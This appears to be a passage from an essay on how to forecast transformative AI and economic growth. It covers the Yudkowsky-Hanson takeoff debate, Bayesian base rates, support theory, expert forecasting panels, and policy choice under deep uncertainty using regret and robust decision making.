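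Yudkowsky has also said that models like GPT-3 support his view, since a simple design worked across many subjects. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he predicted that a human-level AI would have to be good at many things, but it is hard to find a clear statement from him that its design would be simple. Readers disagree about whether GPT-4 came from one idea and many chips or from many small improvements, which is roughly what he and Hanson were debating.

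Hanson did slightly better overall, because convergence and computing power matter more than Cyc to how an advance spreads. He based his prediction about convergence on what had happened in other industries, which gives some support to his rule about tested abstractions, but half a dozen predictions are too few to support it strongly. They also don't settle the disagreement over whether a single system would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which was still untested.

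### Forecasts that have only just come due

More recent forecasts are easier to score because more of them give numbers and dates. Some have predicted too much progress and others too little. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

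*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred the other way. It described, almost month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027. They later graded their own early predictions and judged that reality had moved at roughly 65 to 75 percent of the pace they had described. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive eight to thirteen months late. Grading their own work could have biased them, but the result they reported was unflattering. Their forecast was also specific enough for its error to be measured, which makes it better than most of those Muehlhauser reviewed.

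A short forecasting record mostly tests whether someone has the current rate of progress about right, and small errors in a rate grow with time. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that the experts' long-range dates are also too late, or that the scenario's later chapters need only a small delay. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability doubles every six months when it really doubles every five. After one year, he expects a fourfold gain and the true gain is 5.3-fold, a difference that could easily be mistaken for noise. After ten years, his forecast is too low by a factor of sixteen, even if the trend holds.

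Longer records are scarce. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most careful studies of expert forecasters, and Muehlhauser thought they came closest to what he was looking for. In the first study, experts answered questions about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his 2005 book. Most questions in his later project covered one to six months. Tetlock has said that accuracy in the first study fell towards chance by five years out, but when Muehlhauser looked at the scores, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Technology may be more predictable than politics. Luu points out that in 1980 it was much easier to guess that computers would keep getting smaller and faster than to foresee the Arab Spring.

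But that guess was about computers. Test scores are the kind of thing forecasters have always predicted best, and the historical evidence suggests that people who predict them well will do worse at predicting the technology's effects on the economy. An expert who underestimates next year's scores can still be right that most firms will change slowly.

Short-range results can count against a long-range claim more easily than they can establish it. If a theory requires something to happen by a certain year and it doesn't, either the theory or its timing is wrong. For example, the early grades for *AI 2027* were a reason to move its dates back, but they couldn't show whether automated research, once it arrived, would transform everything else.

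## How an argument becomes a probability

People have made good arguments for technologies that transformed the world economy, and also for some that didn't, such as airships. A forecaster who hears a convincing argument for a new technology can't tell how far it should change his mind unless he knows how often equally convincing arguments have come before a failure.

### What a good story is worth

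Suppose one in every 100 technologies that excite experts later raises the growth rate of the world economy. Suppose also that 90 percent of these successes had a plausible story beforehand about how they would do it, and that 20 percent of the failures did. Out of 1,000 technologies, 10 succeed, and 9 of those had a story. Of the 990 that fail, 198 had a story. That makes 207 technologies with a story, of which 9, or about 4 percent, succeeded.

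But clever people can think of a story for almost anything. If 80 percent of the failures had one, the technologies with stories would include 792 failures and 9 successes. A technology with a story would then have a 9 in 801 chance of success, or about 1 percent, and the forecaster would have learned almost nothing from hearing the story.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers more quickly:

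odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It is 90/20, or 4.5, in the first case and 90/80, or about 1.1, in the second. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives 4.5 to 99 in the first case and about 1.1 to 99 in the second.

The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because hardly anyone collects the stories people told about failed technologies. But a forecaster can look for stories that are harder to make up. A specific account of who will buy the technology, and what they will stop buying to pay for it, should be rarer among failures than a general prediction of a revolution.

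| Base rate | Story for 90% of successes and 20% of failures | Story for 90% of successes and 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 53% |

The probabilities in this table depend heavily on the base rate, which depends on the reference class. With the same story, a forecaster can arrive at a probability of less than half a percent or more than 80 percent. Even the careful counts of sudden jumps in technology gave base rates ranging from 8 to 32 percent, which a likelihood ratio of 4.5 turns into probabilities of 28 and 68 percent.

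Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised another writer for paying too little attention to the difference between being permitted to use a base rate as one's probability and being required to. Someone who knows only that a ticket is one of a million in a fair lottery has to put its chance of winning at one in a million. People forecasting AI may start from the record of past inventions, but they aren't required to use its base rate as their probability, because they know a good deal about AI that sets it apart from most of those inventions.

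But a forecaster who uses that knowledge can count the same argument twice. He might move AI from "inventions that excited experts" to "changes in what does the inventing" because he believes the story about self-improvement. This raises the base rate from, say, 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. He might then also multiply by 4.5 because of the same story.

### Hockey sticks

Hanson argued in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", a post of 4 December 2008 collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that people who predict explosive growth nearly always have a coherent story. The title refers to the sales projections of the dot-com boom, which started flat and then shot upwards. Yudkowsky had argued the day before that an AI improving itself would do so either very slowly or explosively fast, because only a narrow range of speeds lay in between.

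In reply, Hanson imagined a firm that has analysed many models of demand for its product, almost all of which show demand growing either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. Investors lose most of their million dollars in the slow models but soon make billions in the fast ones. The firm concludes that it is a great investment even if a fast model has only a 0.1 percent chance of being right. If the payoff were $5 billion, that chance would be worth $5 million.

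Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. Anyone can build models in which demand explodes, and the number of such models doesn't show how often demand actually explodes. If the true figure were one investment in 100,000, the chance would be worth $50,000 and the investors should keep their money. Nations and species also have complicated dynamics, he wrote, but few of them grow a thousandfold. His main exception was human history, with its three jumps in growth.

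Yudkowsky replied that most AIs wouldn't take off either, and that designing a good one seemed even harder than writing Microsoft's business plan. But he cited Microsoft and Google as evidence that no universal law prevented such growth, however many foolish companies had promised it. "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence," he wrote. Hanson answered that he had never claimed that explosive growth was impossible.

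Both men were right about different terms in Bayes' rule. A thousand bad business plans don't make the next Microsoft any less likely to exist, so they are no evidence against a good plan. But they do lower the likelihood ratio of a chart that good and bad plans share. An investor who has seen the same chart from hundreds of failed firms learns very little when Microsoft shows it to him, so he needs some sign that the failed firms lacked.

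Yudkowsky thought AI's output would feed back into its own design. He compared this to reinvesting a bond's payments instead of just collecting them. After fifty years, a $1,000 bond paying 5 percent a year comes to $3,500 if the payments are kept in a drawer and about $11,500 if they are reinvested. But reinvestment produces steady exponential growth, which the world economy already has.

His other argument was that human economies run into diminishing returns because of poor incentives, unwieldy organisations, regulation and taxes, which a single mind would plausibly avoid. This argument was better because he at least identified problems that ordinary firms have and an AI might not. Hanson replied that people take the easiest improvements first, and that a single mind would face diminishing returns for the same reason.

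### The doctors who reached 164 percent

To use Bayes' rule, a forecaster has to supply probabilities, and the probability people give an event depends on how it is described. To explain this, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Listing the ways an event could happen generally raises the probability people give it, and listing the alternatives lowers it.

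Even in their own field, experts can overestimate the chances of outcomes they judge separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 doctors at Tel Aviv University. Each doctor judged the chance of one of four outcomes. On average, they gave 14 percent to dying in hospital, 26 percent to leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 percent to living between one and ten years, and 69 percent to living more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the chances should add up to 100 percent, but the averages add up to 164 percent.

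When one group of medical students estimated the chance that the patient would survive his stay in hospital and another group estimated the chance that he would die, the answers added up to 99 percent. This suggests that the doctors were not simply overrating whatever outcome they were asked about. Naming one of two possible outcomes brings the other to mind, but when there are four, people give too little weight to the three that are not named.

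In another test, 59 doctors at Stanford estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. Some saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave that last category 50 percent. Others saw a longer list that also named three of the diseases covered by "none of the above". They gave those three and the remainder 69 percent in total. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and the first group gave it 31 percent while the second gave it 16.

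A detailed account of how an AI company automates its own research corresponds to the named disease, and "something else happens" corresponds to "none of the above". Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. So someone who has just read a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion should write an equally detailed story of a decade in which AI disappoints before giving a probability.

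But more detail doesn't always raise the judged probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues) found that listing typical examples of a category made no difference to its judged probability, and that listing unusual ones lowered it. Support theory, as Tversky and Koehler stated it, can't explain this. If someone asks how likely AI is to transform the economy, "for example by improving furniture glue", people may give a lower estimate because they judge the chance of better glue instead.

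### Many steps or many routes

Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, because it is one more thing that could be false. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work out a specific possibility even if it is unlikely.

A sceptic can produce a low probability by dividing the path to a transformed economy into steps that must all succeed. With eight independent steps at 80 percent each, the chance that all of them succeed is 17 percent. An enthusiast can produce a higher one by listing alternative routes. If five independent routes each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 41 percent.

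Both calculations assume independence, which is rare. Success at one step usually makes the next more likely. If the first of the eight steps has an 80 percent chance, and each later step has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all eight succeed is 56 percent. The routes may also share a requirement. Suppose all five need chips to keep getting cheaper, which has a 20 percent chance, and each route has a 50 percent chance of working if they do. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 41 percent to 19 percent.

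Yudkowsky preferred to list several routes to an outcome. In a post of 9 December 2008, he borrowed an observation from the psychologist Robyn Dawes about lawyers' closing speeches. A prosecutor doesn't tell the jury that the defendant killed to hide a theft, or out of jealousy, or for revenge, because the list would make the prosecutor sound unsure. Yet murder for any of the three reasons is more probable than murder for one in particular. Yudkowsky thought the same prejudice against lists affected forecasts about AI.

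His own list had three routes to a sudden takeoff. Computers might do the research that improves computers. Small changes in design might bring huge gains in ability, as the similarity of human and chimpanzee brains suggested to him. Or an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. He said one could imagine any of these alone causing a takeoff, but called them disjunctive only "to some extent".

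All three routes assume that more or better thinking quickly produces more ability, without long waits for experiments, factories or other people. If that assumption is wrong, all three fail together. Having three routes makes Yudkowsky's conclusion less fragile than a single chain of steps would, but a forecaster shouldn't combine their probabilities as if the routes were independent.

### Either I win or I don't

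In the same post, Yudkowsky described a television interview in which an Australian put his odds of winning a new national lottery at "fifty–fifty", because either he would win or he wouldn't. The man treated winning and losing as equally likely, when he should have divided the possibilities into all the combinations of balls, only one of which was his.

"You won't win" only corrects for the attention the man was giving to one small possibility, though it sounds like a confident prediction that needs evidence. Yudkowsky called such a statement an antiprediction. His other example was aliens on television, who tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. We can say that real aliens probably won't look like that without knowing anything about biology on other planets.

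He then applied the idea to the speed of a takeoff. Nothing in physics makes human timescales special, even though people find it incredible that an AI might go from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. He guessed that a takeoff on the processors of the day would need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the range between them isn't very wide. At two billion operations a second, those numbers of operations would take about six days and 160 years. So he expected a takeoff to last less than a week or more than a century, and thought that any AI taking a century would lose to a faster one.

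The range from six days to 160 years covers four powers of ten, and whether that is wide depends on the scale. The scale from the Planck time, an extremely short interval used in physics, to the age of the universe covers about 61. If every power of ten is equally likely, a point chosen at random has a 7 percent chance of falling within the range on that scale, and a 72 percent chance on a scale from one day to a thousand years. Nothing in the argument favours one scale over the other.

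A lottery machine mixes the balls so that every combination is equally likely, and an inspector can check the machine. Nobody knows of a similar reason for takeoff times to be spread evenly over powers of ten. There is also reason to expect human timescales to be common, because much of the process will take months or years as long as people build the factories and wait for the results of experiments. Yudkowsky himself called his calculation "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". Like the hockey-stick plan, it is flawed because it counts possibilities without evidence of how often each occurs.

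### When the argument itself is wrong

An argument can give a precise probability and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for estimates of catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

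Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a fatal flaw. If it does contain one, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

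One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of doses wrong, even though an arithmetic mistake can kill a patient.

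They also divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculation is correct. In forecasts about technology and growth, the problem is usually the model. If a forecaster puts the probabilities of the three parts at 95, 60 and 95 percent, multiplying them gives the argument a 54 percent chance of being sound.

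An argument of that quality should not make anyone very confident either way. If it implies a 90 percent chance of explosive growth, a forecaster who would otherwise say 1 percent should say about 49 percent. A sceptic with an equally reliable argument for 0.1 percent, who would otherwise say 10 percent, should say about 5 percent. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones. Forecasters still need an estimate to use if the argument fails, and getting one usually means choosing a reference class again.

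A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, since both would have to be wrong.

### A constant chance or a known distance

A probability for the century also has to be spread over its years. Hanson gave AI Impacts two pictures of progress. In one, the chance is a constant one in 200 each year, which comes to 5 percent within ten years and 22 percent within fifty. In the other, progress is steady toward a goal about 200 years away, which makes the chance practically zero over both periods.

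The two views also differ on how a forecast should change when ten years pass without the goal being reached. If the chance is constant, the forecast stays the same, whereas steady progress brings the goal ten years closer. Someone who believes progress is steady and the field is only halfway there should give the next five years a much lower probability than the 2.5 percent that a constant chance implies.

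A forecaster who isn't sure which view is right can combine them, weighting each by the probability that it is right. If he gives the constant-chance view a one in ten probability of being right, his chance of a breakthrough next year is one in 2,000. Nearly all of that comes from the constant-chance view, even though he thinks it is probably wrong.

A forecast based on steady progress can still give an early date. Like Hanson, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, measures the pace of progress and estimates how far AI has to go, but it expects AI to reach the goal within a few years. Its goal is an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

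Its simplest model, from August 2026, starts with how much AI speeds up those engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guess is that they now work twice as fast as they would without AI, and that the automated coder will arrive when they work 20 times as fast. He assumes that the extra speed, meaning this multiple minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

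The date is sensitive to the starting speed-up. If it starts at 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible, the same calculation gives about 44 months and a date in 2030. If it starts at the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported, and the extra speed doubles every 3.6 months, the calculation gives under ten months, though Kokotajlo thinks the engineers probably overestimated their speed-up.

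The group also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods are not fully independent, because each sets the capability needed for an automated coder within the same larger model, and the same people chose the parameters. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters but may have been subconsciously biased.

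Its forecasters do allow for errors in the model. For Brendan Halstead, the model produced a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90 percent chance by January 2035. He found those figures too confident and reduced them to 60 and 80 percent. Under the formula of Ord and colleagues, someone would make the first reduction if they had 80 percent confidence in the model and would put the chance at 20 percent if the model were wrong. Lifland also moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he did with the group's previous model, and he thinks events have so far supported that adjustment.

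### What the forecasters say

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a four-month tournament on threats to human survival that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and about a 20 percent chance by 2050. The experts gave it 3 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2050.

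The institute later brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, to find out why they disagreed, and they still disagreed at the end. Under Bayes' rule, this can happen even when everyone is reasonable. Two people can agree that an argument has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, but if one starts from a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other from 1 in 10, they will end at 0.4 percent and 33 percent. More discussion of the argument won't resolve their disagreement, because it comes from their different starting probabilities.

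AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes forecasts of human extinction more harshly, saying they don't come from any validated model or method. The essay does not extend this criticism to forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the institute's current panel of AI experts.

That panel answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

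The condition is easy to lose when people repeat the date. Multiplying by 80 percent gives only a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the chance passes one half around 2057. (The calculation is rough, because medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly.)

The definition is also demanding. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The question also calls for a forecast of what the panelists will agree on. A similar question was about what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios. In 2025 the institute reworded a report after readers complained that it had presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios.

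The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 percent that it would rank with farming, and 11 percent that it would rank with the rise of humans. The top two levels together therefore received 35 percent, while the same multiplication gives AGI only about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Some of the gap could arise because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, and AI might match farming without meeting the definition of AGI. But the gap would also appear if people give higher numbers when a question asks about importance in general than when it lists what a machine must do.

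There is a lot of doubt that the median doesn't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, so much of the spread would remain even if the experts all agreed.

The panel's short-term forecasts again look too slow. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. Still, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters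 and found none especially reliable, though all had moved their dates earlier.

Such moves can be large. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Since August, the group has stated that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. If the group thinks such a slowdown is at all likely, its dates are earlier than the ones it would give without that assumption.

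Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 arises because the two groups are forecasting different events. An automated coder has a large local effect, since it transforms one kind of work at a few companies. The panel's AGI has to do nearly every kind of office work. Both dates could be right, in which case the two events would be 22 years apart, about half the time electric motors took to spread through American factories. The AI Futures forecasters expect a much shorter gap. Halstead thinks that once AI also speeds up chip design and production, it is quite unlikely to take more than five years to get from an automated coder to an AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

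## Deciding when the probabilities are not known

A government writing next year's budget has to decide before it knows whether AI will transform the economy in the 2030s, in the 2060s or not at all. Forecasters won't have agreed by then, but officials may not need them to, because some decisions would be the same across a wide range of probabilities. Others would change with a small shift, so it helps to work out which kind a decision is before arguing about the probabilities.

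### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where the chances can be calculated, as a casino does for a fair die, or estimated from past cases, as an insurer does for fires. He gave the example of a champagne maker who can't predict which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and so can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He reserved "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can collect a group of similar cases and count the results. A lasting jump in world growth is uncertain in this sense, since Hanson could find at most three such jumps.

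Knight conceded that in a single case the distinction does not affect what a person does. Suppose one man knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, and another knows that it holds three red balls for every black one. If the first man has to bet, he must act as if the two colours were equally likely, whatever he thinks of that estimate.

The distinction matters more when he can do something besides bet. He can learn about the mixture by drawing a few balls first, but he would learn nothing about a fair die's odds from practice throws. An insurer can also offset a loss on one building with premiums from thousands of others. Knight thought a sensible person would nearly always see a decision as one of many, unless his whole fortune or his life depended on it. A society that goes through a change of this size only once has no other cases to offset a loss.

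In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, widened the idea to what they called deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, analysts don't know, or the people deciding can't agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how good or bad each would be. The man at the urn lacks only the probability. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how an advance in AI would spread, so better probability estimates alone would not have settled their dispute.

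### Testing a policy in many futures

In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate electrically, and another thought that three hours would be a long day's work. Some of the commentators forecast well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would. Lempert and colleagues therefore suggest considering many possible futures and looking for a policy that works tolerably well in nearly all of them.

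Their method, robust decision making, starts with a list of policies, a list of things the decision-makers can't control, and several measures of success. A computer model simulates each policy in hundreds to millions of possible futures. For each future, the analysts find the best policy on the list and record how far each of the others falls short of it, which they call regret. A robust policy has small regret in a wide range of futures, by the standards of people who want different things. When a policy looks promising, the analysts search for futures in which it does badly, revise it to cope with them, and run the model again.

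Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this by asking how to keep the world economy growing through the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They began with 16 fixed policies. One, Slight Speed-Up, made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point faster. They tested it in 121 futures with different rates of economic growth and pollution reduction. When they counted only living standards in rich countries, it had little regret in almost every future. When they counted the whole world and its environment, its regret was overwhelming in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. None of the 16 policies did well on all four measures they used.

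They then tried policies that change course. Some set environmental targets and adjusted the effort to meet them. These were more robust than any fixed policy, but a wider search found futures in which they also failed. A further revision, Safety Valve, set ten-year targets and adjusted policy every year to reach them, but only within cost limits. It did well by all four measures in nearly all the futures.

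Lempert and colleagues used probabilities only for the few futures in which the Safety Valve policy still failed. They calculated how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice, and left decision-makers to judge how likely they actually were. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

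The method still requires some judgements about probability. Analysts who leave out a future are treating it as impossible. If they choose the policy that does well in the largest share of futures, they are treating all the futures as equally likely, much as Yudkowsky did with powers of ten when he estimated how long a takeoff would last. Lempert and colleagues advise keeping doubtful futures in, because including an implausible one harms the analysis less than missing one that matters. That is sensible, but for any policy a critic can invent a future in which it fails, and somebody then has to judge that future too unlikely to worry about. The method is good at showing which of these judgements affect the choice of policy.

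### When a rough range is enough

An invented example shows how much of the argument about probability a decision-maker can skip. In it, a technology will change the economy either gradually or abruptly, and the government can prepare fully now, prepare in stages, or wait. The losses below, in billions of dollars, include the cost of preparing and any damage.

| Policy | Loss if gradual | Loss if abrupt | Expected loss, 1% chance of abrupt | Expected loss, 5% chance | Expected loss, 20% chance | Largest regret |
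|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare in stages | 3 | 63 | 3.6 | 6 | 15 | 53 |
| Wait | 0 | 200 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 190 |

Early preparation costs 10 and prevents all the damage. Preparing in stages costs 3 at first, for monitoring and plans, but in the abrupt future a rushed response and some damage cost another 60. If *p* is the probability of the abrupt future, the expected losses are

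prepare early: 10

prepare in stages: 3 + 60*p*

wait: 200*p*

Preparing in stages is better than waiting when 140*p* is more than 3 (*p* above about 2.1 percent), and better than early preparation when 60*p* is less than 7 (*p* below about 11.7 percent). Officials who agree that the chance is somewhere between 3 and 10 percent can therefore start the first stage without agreeing on an exact figure.

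If the true chance is slightly outside the range, preparing in stages adds little to the expected loss. At 15 percent, for example, the expected loss is 12, compared with 10 for early preparation. At 50 percent, preparing in stages has an expected loss of 33, so officials still need to know that the chance isn't that high.

A government with no idea of the probability might use the statistician Leonard Savage's rule and choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how much more a policy loses in a given future than the best policy for that future. Waiting is best in the gradual future, with a loss of 0, and early preparation is best in the abrupt one, with a loss of 10. Preparing in stages therefore has a regret of 3 in the gradual future and 53 in the abrupt one. Early preparation has regrets of 10 and 0, so a government following the rule would choose it.

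The rule would pick early preparation even if the chance of an abrupt change were one in a million, in which case waiting would have an expected loss of $200,000 and early preparation would cost $10 billion. Lempert and colleagues mention this oversensitivity to improbable disasters as one of the rule's faults. Another is that people in a group can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to each future.

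The rule's choice can also depend on policies that it rejects. Suppose someone adds a reckless fourth policy that gains 60 in the gradual future and loses 300 in the abrupt one. Early preparation now falls 70 short of the best result in the gradual future, while the largest regret from preparing in stages is 63. The rule therefore switches to preparing in stages, although nobody wants the reckless policy and the other three are unchanged. Robust decision making also relies on regret, so its results depend on which policies are on the list. It is less exposed to a single extreme case, because analysts look for policies with small regret across many futures.

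The example depends on the losses, and it assumes the government knows them. It also treats a loss of 200 as twenty times as bad as a loss of 10, which is wrong if losing 200 would bankrupt the country. Finally, it assumes that preparing doesn't change how likely the abrupt future is.

The most doubtful figure is probably the loss of 63 from preparing in stages in the abrupt future, because it assumes that the later stages can still do some good. At a 5 percent chance of that future, early preparation and waiting both have an expected loss of 10. If the loss of 63 were instead above 143, preparing in stages would have a higher expected loss than either of them at that chance, and it would not be the best choice at any probability. So officials who agree on a rough probability may still disagree about the size of this loss, and therefore about which option is best.

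### One number or a range

Some people think it is a mistake to give a single probability for something that has never happened. A forecast of 7 percent suggests that the forecaster has grounds for preferring 7 to 4 or 12, and forecasters usually have no such grounds when a change is unprecedented. These critics prefer imprecise probabilities, which means holding a range of probabilities.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns that gives this view some support. One urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black ones, and the other holds a hundred red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences, because red and black would each need less than an even chance, and one of the two must come up.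 The preferences do make sense for someone who thinks the chance of red could be anywhere in a wide range and wants to guard against an unfavorable mixture.

A decision-maker with a range of probabilities can work out which policy is best at each point and see whether it changes. In the government's example, the same policy is best from 3 to 10 percent. Between 1 and 30 percent, each of the three policies is best somewhere, so the government can't choose from the range alone. It could add a rule, such as choosing the policy with the smallest expected loss at the worst point of the range. It would then choose early preparation, which has an expected loss of 10 at its worst point, compared with 21 for preparing in stages and 60 for waiting. But this rule has some of the same problem as Savage's, because one person who insists on including 30 percent can determine the choice.

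Defenders of single numbers reply that every choice implies a probability. If a minister accepts the losses in the table and decides to wait, she is acting as if the chance of an abrupt change were below about 2 percent, even if she says nobody can know it. If she states a number, colleagues can argue with it and someone can later score her forecasts, but a range such as 1 to 99 percent is almost impossible to prove wrong.

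The argument about implied bets is strong, but it doesn't show that the minister has a precise probability in mind. Preparing in stages is the best choice whenever the chance is between about 2 and 12 percent, so choosing it reveals only that range. If she prepares early, she might think the chance is above 12 percent, or she might be following Savage's rule with no probability in mind.

Scoring is also less useful for rare, unprecedented events. Telling with reasonable confidence whether a forecaster's "5 percent" events happen 5 percent of the time, and not 10, would take about 150 of them, and nobody will ever see 150 transformations of the world economy. Forecasters can build a record on nearer-term questions, which is a good reason to ask them for numbers there, but that record is only indirect evidence about how well they forecast the distant one. A stated number with a range around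 it seems the best compromise, provided people check whether their decision changes within the range.

A range doesn't help with outcomes that nobody has thought of. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness, and some have recently studied how people should choose when their list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Knight had already allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. The official planning an irrigation canal can't give a probability to the landowners renting combine harvesters, because he has never heard of such machines.

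He can add a category called "something else", but he has to say how each policy would do in it. Suppose the government gives "something else" a 10 percent chance, an abrupt change 5 percent and a gradual one 85 percent. Without counting losses in the unknown future, the expected loss is 5.7 for preparing in stages, 9 for early preparation and 10 for waiting. So preparing in stages is still the best choice unless its loss in the unknown future exceeds that of early preparation by more than 33 or that of waiting by more than 43.

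Someone who takes unawareness seriously will say that nobody can judge whether it does. That seems too pessimistic for an ordinary policy, because reserve money and people watching for trouble tend to help in many kinds of trouble. The objection is stronger against plans that depend on a detailed picture of the distant future. Lempert and colleagues asked a group of colleagues to imagine surprises and then tested Safety Valve against those surprises. This is worth doing, but it can only test surprises that somebody has thought of.

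Governments also have an official forecast that gives a range. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio and written for governments by a large group of experts, says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at about its current pace, or speed up sharply. A minister can't use this range to decide how much to spend, since almost any outcome would fit one of the three paths. But it does give her a reasonable set of futures for testing her plans, and a plan that works only if progress continues at its current pace would fail in two of them.

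### Waiting for a concrete form

Hanson thinks people should usually wait until a technology exists in a substantial form before putting much effort into its problems. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said they will know more later about how it is built, how it fits into the economy, and who buys it on what terms. He added that they will also have more resources later if they save them now. He expected AI's problems to show clear signs before it was too late, and thought useful work on such problems usually starts from a concrete design.

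He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. "Building up a field way in advance is crazy," he said. He also worried that if the public heard warnings for years before any problem became acute, people would have learned to ignore them by the time one did.

He still thought some people should work on AI risk, because someone always has to ask whether the time has come, and they can't ask it well unless they know the subject. He thought a dozen could be enough, or perhaps a hundred if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory. In the government's example, this would be a very cheap version of preparing in stages.

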